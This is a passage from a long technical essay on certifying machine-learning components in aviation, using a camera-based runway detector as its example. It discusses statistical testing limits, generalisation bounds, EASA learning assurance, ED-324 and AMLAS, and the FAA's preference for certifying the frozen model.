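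The reply is convincing for the runway detector but less so for a network like those in ACAS Xu, where the input domain is well defined and verifiers can partly make up for the missing service experience. Developers of perception networks could first build up service experience in less critical uses, but every retraining changes the weights, and it is unclear how much of the old record would still apply.

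The FAA's position is also less strict than EASA's. The agency's six characteristics of a trained model don't include explainability. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA agreed on a means of compliance for a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The company's initial submission covered the network's design and intended use, its data and training, and its test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't mention any explanation of individual outputs. But this was a level D function that only advises the pilot, so it is weak evidence about more critical functions. The FAA's roadmap expects humans to be able to understand or oversee an AI system's decisions, which would let an applicant offer supervision in place of understanding.

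The hardest objection to answer is that explanations can create false confidence. The bail study shows that a misleading explanation can be worse than none, and Delseny and colleagues found in 2021 that concrete methods for proving an explanation correct were still lacking. The newer tests can expose some bad explanations, but passing them doesn't prove that an explanation is good. If an authority required a convincing heat map for approval, applicants would have an incentive to produce one whether or not it was correct.

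During development, it would be safer to treat an explanation as a source of tests. If a map suggests that the detector relies on the approach lights, engineers can collect images with the lights off and measure the error. That measurement counts as evidence even if the map was not faithful, in which case the engineers have lost only some time. An authority could then reasonably ask applicants to look for such weaknesses and report what they found, without requiring anyone to understand the whole network.

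Explainability in operation needs a firmer requirement whenever safety depends on the pilot catching the component's mistakes. The applicant should then have to show, in trials with pilots, that the displayed information lets them recognise wrong outputs in time.

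## How much can testing the finished model prove?

Much of the evidence about a runway detector has to come from running the frozen model on examples with known answers and counting its mistakes, because nobody can write a complete specification for the detector. Statistics gives exact limits on what that count can show.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose the detector fails on a share p of the approaches it will meet in service, and an assessor tries it on n approaches picked independently from the same conditions. It passes each one with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, a hundred clean tests show very little, because the detector has a 90% chance of managing that. To exclude a failure rate of p or more at 95% confidence, the assessor needs so many tests that a detector with this rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them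 all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, this is roughly 3/p. A plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4.7/p tests. The assessor has to choose the plan in advance, because extending a test only after a failure weakens the confidence.

| Failure rate to exclude | Tests if none may fail | Tests if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 approaches | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
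| 1 in 100,000 approaches | about 300,000 | about 470,000 |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | about 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | about 4.7 billion hours (540,000 years) |

The 95% describes the test, not the individual detector. If manufacturers submitted many detectors that each failed once in 1,000 approaches, about one in twenty would get through 3,000 tests by luck. Good detectors also often fail the test. One that fails once in 3,000 approaches is three times better than required, yet has only a 37% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector can fail only about once in 28,000 approaches.

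Testing also proves less when the tests are not independent. A camera that takes ten images per second produces 3,000 in five minutes, but they come from a few approaches with the same runways, weather and light. A detector that misses the runway in one image will probably miss it in the next, so those 3,000 images provide little more evidence than a handful of independent tests.

### A billion hours

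In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test the most critical systems. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs per second would then need a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A program that just met the requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

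They also examined reliability growth models as a possible shortcut. Developers test a program until it fails, repair the fault and repeat, and the model extrapolates from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. The extrapolation implied that the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would have taken more than 300,000 years. The shortcut looks even less promising for neural networks, because retraining can change every weight and the new network may fail where the old one succeeded.

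Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that rarely receives inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a function received one input per day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would drop to 1.3 years. A runway detector can also process stored images quickly, but someone has to collect them first, and an aircraft has to fly every independent approach in the collection.

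In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that developers of the most critical software usually don't rigorously demonstrate that it is reliable enough. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

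### Evidence from before the test

An assessor usually has some evidence about a model before testing it, and Bayes' theorem lets her combine that evidence with the test results. She assigns a probability to each possible failure rate beforehand, then updates those probabilities with the results. This can save a lot of testing when the required reliability is moderate. For example, if the same frozen model has already handled 2,000 randomly selected approaches in trial service without a failure, she needs only about 1,000 more to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Experience with an earlier version of the model should count for less, but it is hard to say how much less.

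At very high reliability, the assessor's confidence has to come almost entirely from the earlier evidence. She might consider two failure rates possible, one per million hours and one per billion hours. A test of 10,000 hours without a failure is 99% likely at the first rate and practically certain at the second, so it barely changes her opinion about which is right. If she ends up confident in the lower rate, her confidence comes from what she believed before the test, perhaps from design reviews or the team's reputation. Nobody has measured how such evidence relates to failure rates this low.

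If an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure she can be only 50% confident that the next t hours will also be failure-free.

A proof or an exhaustive review can give reason to believe that a small conventional program has no faults, and clean tests then strengthen that belief. This doesn't work for the runway detector, because its developers expect it to make mistakes.

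### Two kinds of generalisation bound

A component that makes some mistakes in the test needs a different calculation. A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, the error on new inputs exceeds the measured error by no more than a stated margin. The simplest one uses only test images and follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which also limits the sampling error in robustness tests. At 95% confidence, the margin is

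ε = √( ln(1/0.05) / (2n) ).

For 10,000 independent test images, ε is about 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. If the detector is wrong on 1% of them, its error rate on new images from the same source is below 2.2%. This holds for any model, whatever its size or training method. When error rates are low, the formula gives a higher limit than necessary. An exact calculation gives a limit of about 1.2% for 100 errors in 10,000 images. For no errors, it gives 0.03%, which matches the 3/p rule.

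The other kind of bound uses the training data and the complexity of the model. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a project for EASA, gives the general form:

gap ≤ √( (complexity + ln(1/δ)) / number of training examples ).

The gap is the difference between the average loss on new data and on the training data, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Complexity matters because a very flexible model can memorise its training examples, and good results on those examples then show little about how it will perform on new data. Such bounds appeal to developers because they don't use up test data, and developers can calculate some of them before training starts.

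Modern networks are so large that such a bound can be too loose to be useful. If complexity is measured by the number of weights, a network with 1.5 million weights and 60,000 training images has a bound of about √(1,500,000/60,000) = 5. For an error rate, that is 500 percentage points, although no error rate can exceed 100%. Researchers call such bounds vacuous. More refined bounds measure complexity by how well the type of model could fit random labels, how far training moved the weights from a distribution chosen beforehand, or how much the model changes when developers replace one training example.

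### What EASA's studies found

EASA's concept paper asks applicants to provide quantifiable generalisation guarantees and then to check them against test data. EASA and the company Daedalean carried out two studies, called CoDANN (Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks), that contributed to EASA's guidance. AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021) reported on the second. According to the MLEAP Consortium, the first study, from 2020, sorted the known generalisation bounds by whether they depend on the training data and the training method. It also suggested that, in practice, developers compute errors on separate validation and test data.

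The consortium of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis then tried to use the bounds. EASA wanted the two-year project to find concrete means of compliance. The researchers selected thirteen published bounds and began with Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale images of clothes in ten classes. They calculated most of the bounds for six networks with about 570,000 to 22 million weights.

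The results are in cross-entropy loss, not error rates. A loss of 0 means the network gives the right class a probability of 100%, and a network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3. The bounds on the gap ranged from 1.8 to 62,218 before training and from 1.2 to 147 after it. The gap the researchers measured was at most 0.4, so the networks generalised well, but the bounds were too loose to show this.

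The bounds were not much better as a guide to design. Before training, most of them ranked networks with fewer weights higher, and they ranked the smallest of the fully connected networks first. When the researchers tuned these networks on validation data, a larger one performed better.

A smaller network, with about 425,000 weights, was then built to tighten the bounds. One bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8. Together with a training loss of about 0.2, this guarantees an average loss below 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to giving the right class a probability of about 37%. Another bound fell to 0.54, but its theorem assumes a convex loss function, which has no local minima where training could get stuck short of the best solution. Neural networks don't generally satisfy that assumption. The smaller network was also slightly less accurate, classifying 89% of the test images correctly, compared with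 91% for the larger one. A developer who has to produce a tight bound may therefore choose the less accurate network.

The researchers also found limits to adding artificial data, which they made by rotating and shifting the training images. As the training set grew from 60,000 images, the loss on the test images fell until the set reached 100,000 and then rose, because the altered images no longer represented the originals. A formula that only counts training examples would have predicted steady improvement up to a million.

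The consortium also applied the bounds to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft skin, and ACAS Xu. The bounds could be tight for relatively small networks but were too loose to guarantee anything for deep ones. This limits their value for certification, because engineers can often formally verify small networks with few inputs, while perception requires deep networks. Instead of a single guarantee, the consortium recommends several kinds of evidence, including simulations, statistical comparisons of models and an expert analysis of the remaining errors. This is reasonable advice for developers, but it doesn't give an authority a number to compare with a safety requirement.

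### What a test score takes for granted

All the calculations above assume that the test examples represent the conditions of use, with each condition as frequent as it will be in service. If the detector errs on 0.01% of daytime approaches and 1% of approaches at dusk, and dusk makes up 1% of the test, the measured error rate will be about 0.02%. An airline that flies 10% of its approaches at dusk will see about 0.11%, more than five times as much. To prevent this, someone has to know how often the airline flies in each condition. The executive summary of the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* describes tests of several tools for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative, and concludes that the information the tools give remains "fuzzy" and needs rigorous expert analysis.

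The developers must also never have used the test examples. Using them to choose between models spoils the test, even if no model was trained on them. If 100 variants of the detector all have a true error rate of 1%, each will make about ten mistakes on average on the same 1,000 images, but if their mistakes are independent, the best variant will typically make about three. Developers who pick that variant and report its score will claim an error rate of 0.3%. An assessor can correct for this by replacing ln(1/0.05) with ln(100/0.05) in Hoeffding's margin, which raises it from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points for 10,000 images. The assessor must know that there were 100 variants, and the correction fails if the developers used early test results to design later ones.

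The test labels must also be correct. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect detector will appear to make about 300 mistakes in 300,000 tests. People can recheck those 300 images and correct the labels. But if the detector has learned to reproduce a wrong label, its output will match that label, and nobody will recheck the image.

Finally, a test result applies only while conditions stay the same as in the test. A new camera, different runway lights or an airport in another climate can change the error rate even if the model doesn't change.

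An assessor can't tell from a model's weights and test score how the test data were collected or used. Two companies could submit identical weights, each with a report of no failures in 3,000 approaches. One company recorded the approaches at random after freezing the model, while the other used them to choose between a hundred variants. The two models will perform equally well in service, but only the first company has shown that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Bounds based on training data don't solve this problem, because most of them assume that the training examples are an independent sample of the conditions of use.

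### Making the test the core of certification

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) propose that the assessor control the test. Their position paper on the draft EU AI Act, *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, objects that the draft demanded a huge volume of documentation but set no testable level of quality. They want a statistical test to be the mandatory core of every assessment.

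Under this proposal, the applicant first defines the application's "technical distribution". For camera images, nobody can write this as a formula, so the applicant describes in words how one could collect random samples one at a time, specifying the sensor, the region and any restrictions on use. The description must be clear enough for independent engineers to understand it the same way. The applicant then derives minimum performance requirements from a risk analysis. Finally, the model has to meet those requirements on independent random samples drawn after training has finished.

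Collecting the test images after the model is finished is the most useful part of the test, because nobody can tune a model to images that don't yet exist. Nessler and colleagues reject a permanent official test set because, once a certificate depended on it, information about its contents would sooner or later reach developers, who could tune their models to it. The researchers compare their own test with the randomised trials of new medicines.

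They also reject rules about the content of training data, which they call "at best futile and at worst counterproductive". Developers may have good reasons to train on an unrepresentative set, for instance by adding extra images of dusk, and a representative set doesn't guarantee a fair or accurate model. This argument works against such rules but is weaker against a request to see records, because a single fresh test doesn't show everything that came before it, such as earlier failures. If an applicant may try again with a new sample after each failure, a detector exactly at the permitted limit has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so the authority has to count the attempts.

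Nessler and colleagues concede that the test doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because these are not random samples from normal use, and that it works best for models with frozen weights. They haven't solved the problem of differences between test conditions and later use either. One of the three, Doms, leads AI services at the certification company TÜV Austria, which would benefit if such tests became mandatory. That is a reason to check the proposal carefully, but the statistics behind it are standard.

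### From level D to level A

At low assurance levels, the proposal is practical. Suppose the detector only draws a marker on a display and is allowed to fail on 1 approach in 1,000. An airline with 100 aircraft that each land four times a day makes 3,000 approaches in about eight days. It could run the detector without showing the pilots its output, and choose the approaches at random over a full year to include every season. Precise position data could supply the right answer for most of them. This would be strong evidence about typical performance, and the assessor would not need to see any training images.

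The amount of testing needed grows quickly as the failure limit gets stricter. For large aeroplanes, the usual limits per flight hour are 10⁻⁵ for a major failure (level C), 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one (level B) and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one (level A). These limits apply to the whole function, so they are only a rough guide for a single component. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, a test without failures at level C would take 100 aircraft one year. Level B would take 10,000 aircraft one year, and level A would take the same fleet 100 years. EASA currently restricts learned components to levels C and D, which are roughly the levels at which such testing is feasible before approval.

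The comparison with medicine fails at the same point. A trial with 3,000 patients can rule out a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, but not one that affects one in a million. Doctors accept this limit because they can weigh a medicine's benefits against rare harm.

Nessler and colleagues mention that the tester can reduce the effort by including artificial samples, or by taking more samples from critical conditions and correcting for this in the calculation. Both methods need a precise mathematical justification. If the detector failed only in fog, testing mostly in fog would greatly reduce the testing needed, but the tester would first have to show that the detector almost never fails in clear weather, which takes as many clear approaches as before. Artificial samples only show how the model performs in the simulator until someone shows that the simulator is realistic enough.

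A monitor doesn't remove the problem either, because the assessor has to measure how often the monitor misses the detector's own failures. If the detector fails once in a million hours, the monitor can miss at most 1 in 1,000 of those failures to keep undetected ones to one per billion hours. To confirm that rate, the assessor needs to see the monitor catch about 3,000 failures without missing any. Collecting that many failures takes about 3 billion hours, the same time as testing the whole system directly.

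## What does it involve to certify data and training?

The finished model doesn't show how the developers collected or used their data, so EASA also wants evidence about the learning phase. It calls this learning assurance. The definition quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues describes planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. It also requires the resulting component to meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, be sufficiently robust and generalise well enough.

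EASA developed the approach in the two CoDANN studies with Daedalean, a Swiss startup that builds camera-based systems for aircraft. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), the first study used visual landing guidance as its example and the second used traffic detection. AIN (2024) lists the landing system among the use cases in EASA's concept paper. The system relies on a high-resolution camera and only assists the pilot, so it closely resembles the runway detector. According to Daedalean's product roadmap, EASA's first guidance used a concept of learning assurance from May 2020. The cooperation probably made the process more practical, but it also means that a future applicant helped shape the requirements it would have to meet.

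### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the system requirements to the code, then up the right side, testing the parts and then the whole system. For machine learning, EASA and Daedalean added a second V to make a W. Developers go down from the requirements through the data to training, then up to verify the trained model. They go down again to turn the model into software or hardware for the aircraft, and up to verify the installed version and the system around it. The diagram in EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) also includes a step for independent verification of the data and the learning.

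For the runway detector, the steps could look like this:

| Step | What the applicant produces | What the assessor checks | Fault it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operational design domain | The largest permitted error and the conditions of use | Whether both follow from the safety assessment | A limit or condition that nobody stated |
| Data collection | Images with the date, airport, camera and weather | Whether each condition has enough approaches | Missing or very rare conditions |
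| Labelling | Labels, written instructions and results of rechecks | A random sample of the labels | Wrong or inconsistent labels |
| Splitting | Lists of the training, validation and test images | Whether the sets share flights or airports | A test that contains familiar scenes |
| Training | Model design, settings, software versions and logs | Whether the records lead to this exact model | The wrong version of the data, or tuning on test images |
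| Verification of the trained model | Error rates and robustness results for each condition | Whether they meet limits set beforehand | Poor performance on new images |
| Conversion | A description of every change to the model | Outputs before and after the change | Rounding errors or altered image processing |
| Verification on the aircraft's computer | Test results for the installed component and the system | Whether performance still meets the requirements | Delays and integration errors |

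### Coverage of the operating conditions

Two of EASA's objectives, DM-07 and DM-08, deal with data quality. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants must clearly define requirements for their data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and then verify that the data meets them. For the runway detector, an applicant might require at least 100 approaches for each combination of conditions and no more than one wrong label in 1,000. Writing down such limits before collecting the data prevents developers from choosing limits that their existing data happens to meet.

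Suppose the operational design domain covers approaches by day and at dusk to asphalt and concrete runways, in clear weather, light rain or haze. The developers have recorded 5,000 approaches:

| Weather | Light | Asphalt runway | Concrete runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Day | 2,600 | 900 |
| Clear | Dusk | 240 | 60 |
| Light rain | Day | 500 | 150 |
| Light rain | Dusk | 45 | 0 |
| Haze | Day | 380 | 110 |
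| Haze | Dusk | 15 | 0 |

Two of the twelve combinations of conditions have no approaches, and three more have fewer than 100. The developers would miss these gaps if they counted each condition separately, because 360 approaches at dusk, 695 in rain and 1,220 to concrete runways would look adequate.

The empty cells should also make the assessor suspicious. If dusk, rain and concrete occurred independently, about 12 of the 5,000 approaches would combine all three, and the probability of finding none would be about 1 in 200,000. So the gap is probably not due to chance. For example, white markings are hard to see on pale concrete, and someone may have discarded the darkest images as defective. In that case, the developers removed the images that the detector would find most difficult.

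The developers can fill the gap by flying more approaches. Artificial images are cheaper, but the applicant would have to show that they are realistic enough. The developers can instead exclude the combination from the operational design domain, but then the aircraft or its crew must be able to recognise these conditions and stop using the detector.

Data is representative if its mix of conditions matches the mix in service, which is different from being complete. If airlines fly 7% of their approaches at dusk, the collection above represents dusk well overall even though it is incomplete. A collection with 400 approaches in every cell would be complete but unrepresentative, because half of its approaches would be at dusk. It may be good for training, but a plain average of the errors on it would misstate the error rate in service. Halldale quotes EASA as expecting training, validation and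 test data to represent operating conditions accurately. Applied strictly to the mix of conditions, this expectation would discourage developers from adding extra images of rare conditions to the training set, an effect Nessler and colleagues object to.

Adding conditions to a coverage table leaves fewer approaches in each combination. If the developers also distinguished four seasons, three states of the lens and whether the runway lights are on, the twelve combinations would become 288, with about 17 approaches in each on average. The table also can't reveal that the data lack a condition nobody thought to list. If all the runways in the images were open, the detector may well report a closed one, marked with a large painted cross, as a normal place to land.

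### Labels and splits

The people who label runways in the training data need precise instructions. For example, at some airports aircraft may not land on the first part of the pavement, and the threshold is painted further along. If half the labellers mark the start of the pavement and the others mark the threshold, the detector learns a position between the two and may guide aircraft to a point short of the threshold.

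Developers can have two people label each image and examine any disagreement. If each labeller independently makes a mistake in 1% of images, both will mislabel only 1 image in 10,000. But if the instructions don't mention displaced thresholds, both may make the same mistake, and comparing their labels won't reveal it. An assessor who knows the rules of the air can find the omission by reading the instructions. She can also check a random sample of labels. If she finds no mistakes in 3,000 labels, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, by the same calculation as for tests without a failure.

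The split into training, validation and test sets can go wrong even if every image and label is perfect. Suppose each of the 5,000 approaches yields 100 images, and 70% of all images are randomly assigned to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing. Almost every approach will then have images in all three sets. Many test images will be nearly identical to training images taken a moment earlier, so the detector can score well by memorizing the training images. The developers should instead keep all images from the same approach, and preferably from the same airport, in the same set. The assessor can check this from a list of the flights in each set.

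According to Halldale, EASA's proposed rules require the data to be traceable and the data sets to be independent of each other. In practice, an assessor could pick a test image at random and ask which flight it came from, who labelled it and which models have already processed it. If the applicant can't answer, a good test score is much weaker evidence that the model works.

### Records of training and unqualified tools

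Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants the whole path documented, from raw data through the training runs to the installed model, so that engineers can trace how each version was made and find the cause of an anomaly. Engineers can also use these records to catch simple mix-ups. If developers correct 2,000 labels but accidentally train on the old file, the model may still do quite well in tests, but the records will show that it wasn't trained on the approved data.

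Training also depends on graphics processors, drivers and large software libraries, most of which were not developed to aviation standards. EASA asks applicants to identify this training environment, but they have to qualify it only if they claim credit for it (objective LM-03). Qualifying a tool means showing that engineers can rely on its output without fully checking it. If they verify the output anyway, the tool needs no such evidence. Aviation often treats compilers, which translate code for a computer, in the same way. EASA also suggests that AI-based tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified.

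A manufacturer that retrains the detector every few months might claim credit for its training process, arguing that the process reliably produces good models, so a new version needs fewer tests than the first. It would then have to qualify the training environment, which it would not have to do if it tested each version in full.

The exception for training tools makes EASA's approach less demanding than the term "learning assurance" suggests. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the agency prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment, and that it concentrates on the fixed model and its integration. A bug in a training library is acceptable as long as the resulting model passes verification. Errors in the data are not exempt in this way, because the data are used both to train the model and to verify it. If the same wrong labelling instruction applies to the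 training and test sets, the model will pass a test that it should fail. EASA explains more broadly that the behaviour of a machine-learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". The data and learning process do cause the behaviour, but by exempting training tools EASA accepts that engineers can measure that behaviour without trusting everything that produced it.

### Verification before and after conversion

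After training, the applicant measures the model's performance on independent data, using metrics chosen for the purpose (objectives LM-02 and LM-05). EASA also asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds (LM-04), although the bounds available for large image networks are mostly too loose to help. The applicant must also consider noise, small disturbances and adverse conditions, and give engineers and assessors some explanation of how the model works.

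The coverage table shows that the test set may provide little evidence about rare combinations. If 15% of the approaches go into the test set, it will contain 750 approaches, but only about two in haze at dusk on asphalt. If all 750 succeed and are representative of service, the assessor can exclude an overall failure rate above 0.4% at 95% confidence. For the two in haze at dusk on asphalt, the same calculation excludes only failure rates above 78%.

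The verified model usually can't run on an aircraft in its original form. Developers train it on powerful machines, with tools that may not suit the aircraft's computer, so other engineers have to convert it. EASA requires applicants to document every transformation and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour (LM-06).

For example, engineers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. If they use 8 bits for weights between −1 and 1, there are 256 possible values about 0.008 apart, and each weight changes by up to 0.004. When a node adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, these errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical total error of about 0.07, but in the worst case they add up to almost 4. Most images will get the same answer as before. Those that don't will probably be ones for which "runway" and "no runway" had nearly equal scores, so the engineers should include many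 such images when they compare the two versions.

Conversion can also introduce faults outside the network. If the flight software shrinks camera images by a different method from the training software, or swaps the red and blue values, the network will receive images unlike those it learned from. A review of the network's code wouldn't reveal the mismatch, because that code would be correct.

After conversion, the applicant tests the component on the aircraft's computer and then as part of the system. Speed matters as much as accuracy, because if the detector needs 0.3 seconds per image and the aircraft approaches at 70 metres per second, the aircraft travels 21 metres before the detector reports a position. The approval also depends on the platform. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, any later change to the computer or the development environment requires an analysis of which objectives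 the applicant must meet again.

### ED-324 and AMLAS

EASA's objectives describe what an applicant should achieve. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the agency provides no guidelines on the tools and methods to use. The draft industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to fill part of this gap, as DO-178C does for conventional software.

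The draft uses the same W shape and concept of learning assurance. It adds a layer between the standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware items, which stay as they are. In this layer, developers check that the requirements for the learned component are correct and complete, then verify the datasets, the descriptions of data processing and the trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the existing item standards can't cover the conversion of the trained model into the implemented one, because engineers can only judge whether the two still match after integrating the implemented model into the surrounding system or software.

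The draft is narrower than EASA's guidance in other respects. In slides presented to the FAA in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE exclude human factors and information security from its scope, which separate groups are studying. The first edition covers only supervised learning that ends before installation. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground systems for air traffic. A system's effect on safety determines which objectives it must meet.

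According to the slides, a deployed model is software and is either correct or incorrect. A model that is expected to make mistakes can still be correct if its requirements state a permitted error rate. The committee also calls its approach performance-based, because it considers safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That goes too far, since a detector can meet an average threshold and still fail at every dusk landing in haze.

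AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published at the University of York in 2021, organises similar work as an argument. AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope of the assurance, setting safety requirements for the model, managing data, training, verifying the model and deploying it. At each stage, the developers collect evidence and use a template to write down how it supports a safety claim. They must justify their requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and they verify the model on data that the people training it have not seen.

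The runway detector's developers would show under ED-324 that they had met an agreed list of objectives, whereas under AMLAS they would have to explain, for instance, why 100 approaches per combination are enough to support the claim that the detector works at dusk. Such explanations make weak reasoning easier to notice, but they require more work from the assessor, who has to judge a new argument each time. AMLAS is not specific to aviation and does not replace an authority's decision on what rigour each assurance level needs. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention it as one of the sources considered in writing ED-324, along with the DEEL white paper and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products.

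### Rules in late 2026

EASA's guidance has not yet become law. NPA 2025-07 proposes general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work together with them (Level 2). These AI levels describe the human's role and are separate from the assurance levels A to E. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond in September.

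A second proposal is meant to apply the general standards to airworthiness and other fields. Unmanned Airspace reported that it would follow in 2026, but it had not appeared by September. The concept paper is not final either, as comments on Proposed Issue 3 closed on 12 August. Meanwhile, EASA can rely on special conditions, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority has drawn on EASA's Level 1 guidance for a special condition of its own.

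ED-324 also missed its June target and was still a draft in late October. The first ballot at SAE drew roughly 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second one for March 2026. EUROCAE expects to publish the supporting information and use cases in June 2027, six months after the standard, so the first applicants may have to work without official examples. EASA is concerned about the delay because it wants to use the standard in its rulemaking. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will recognise ED-324 only if the standard keeps its full technical scope, covers both aircraft and air traffic services, and reflects a wide range of industry practice.

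For now, both frameworks are limited to levels C and D. Under ED-324, developers first assess what a failure could do, and they can't use the standard if that assessment gives a level above C. EASA does not lower a network's assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. The limit in the new rules could differ slightly. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial summary of NPA 2025-07, reports that the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, which on its own would rule out level A but not level B.

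### Waiting for the first approval

Forecasts of the first European approval have repeatedly been too optimistic. In its roadmap, Daedalean aimed to get level C approval for both its traffic detector and its landing guidance in 2023. It also planned to let the landing system control the aircraft in an emergency at level B in 2024, which EASA's current limit rules out. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 as the expected date for the traffic detector. In October 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. At that time, the FAA and EASA were both working on Daedalean's detector.

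CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said an AI-based traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. But the overview of its AI work that EASA prepared for a September 2026 conference names no approved learned system. EASA would probably have mentioned an approval, so the first one most likely had not happened by then.

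In July 2026, EASA certified a system for Embraer's E2 jets that warns pilots when an aircraft may run off the end of the runway, but this isn't evidence that a learned component has passed certification. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first AI applications to be in systems of this kind. However, Boursorama's *Embraer obtient une certification pour son système de prévention* describes the system as using algorithms that Embraer developed to assess braking performance, with no indication that it learned them from data. Conventional programs can also assess braking performance.

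### Evidence that the process makes models safer

EASA bases its case for learning assurance on a prediction, reported in AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, that its framework "should significantly reduce the operational safety risks" of high-risk AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the aim is to provide confidence equivalent to that from conventional processes. Neither source cites a comparison between models developed with and without the process, and no products have been approved, so there are no accident or failure rates to examine.

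EASA's concept paper applies some of its objectives to use cases such as visual landing, automatic taxiing and corrosion inspection, to check that applicants can meet them. These trials are useful, but they don't show that the resulting models are safer.

The individual steps are easier to defend than the process as a whole. GE's network did much better at night once its training images included other times of day, which confirms that coverage matters. However, the researchers learned this by testing trained networks. A broad enough test would have exposed the fault without anyone inspecting the training data, although it would not have explained the cause.

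That objection doesn't apply to faults in the test itself. If training and test images come from the same flights, the score will be too high, and only someone who examines the split can tell. This is a good reason to require records of the test data, but a weaker reason for detailed requirements on the training data.

An authority could test learning assurance directly by asking several teams to build a runway detector, having half of them follow EASA's objectives, and then trying all the detectors on new landing approaches. Telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% would take about 4,700 approaches per detector, which is practical because every detector can process the same recordings. The main cost would be the teams. The test would need more than two or three, because teams differ in skill and a comparison that small would mostly measure that difference.

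## Why do some hold that only the finished model should be certified?

Until someone shows that learning assurance produces safer models, an authority could leave the learning phase to the developers and concentrate on the frozen model. In the strictest version of this view, an assessor tests and analyses the model and examines the equipment around it, but never asks for the training data or settings. Several American manufacturers favour something close to this. The FAA leans towards it more than EASA does, although neither agency adopts the strictest version.

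### What flies is the model

The simplest argument is that the training images and graphics processors stay on the ground, so they can harm a passenger only through the model's weights, which an assessor can examine.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA raised this concern about the draft standard ED-324 and told manufacturers that its six characteristics of a trained model were things to measure. But the three authors work for manufacturers, and one works for Collins Aerospace, which was discussing its own network with the agency, so the FAA's own statements are better evidence of its position.

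The clearest argument comes from Trung Pham, the agency's chief adviser on machine learning. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, a presentation to a workshop of the UN's aviation agency, Pham (2025) points out that the requirements for a piece of equipment come from the system around it, so they are the same whether engineers program the equipment or train it. He concludes that verification "should also be independent of the developer's choice of how to develop it". According to a disclaimer, the slides offer only an engineering perspective, so they are not official policy.

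Official policy is less direct. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from 2024, separates a model, which is "just a mathematical function", from its implementation, which is "entirely traditional". The agency expects its existing safety rules to be adequate for frozen models, because those rules require equipment to perform its intended function whatever technology it uses. It considers existing software guidance inadequate, since nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements. It therefore suggests stress-testing the component extensively, then testing it further in the system and the aircraft. It also proposes that industry write a standard for validating algorithms as black boxes, for learned components where such validation is enough, but sets no date.

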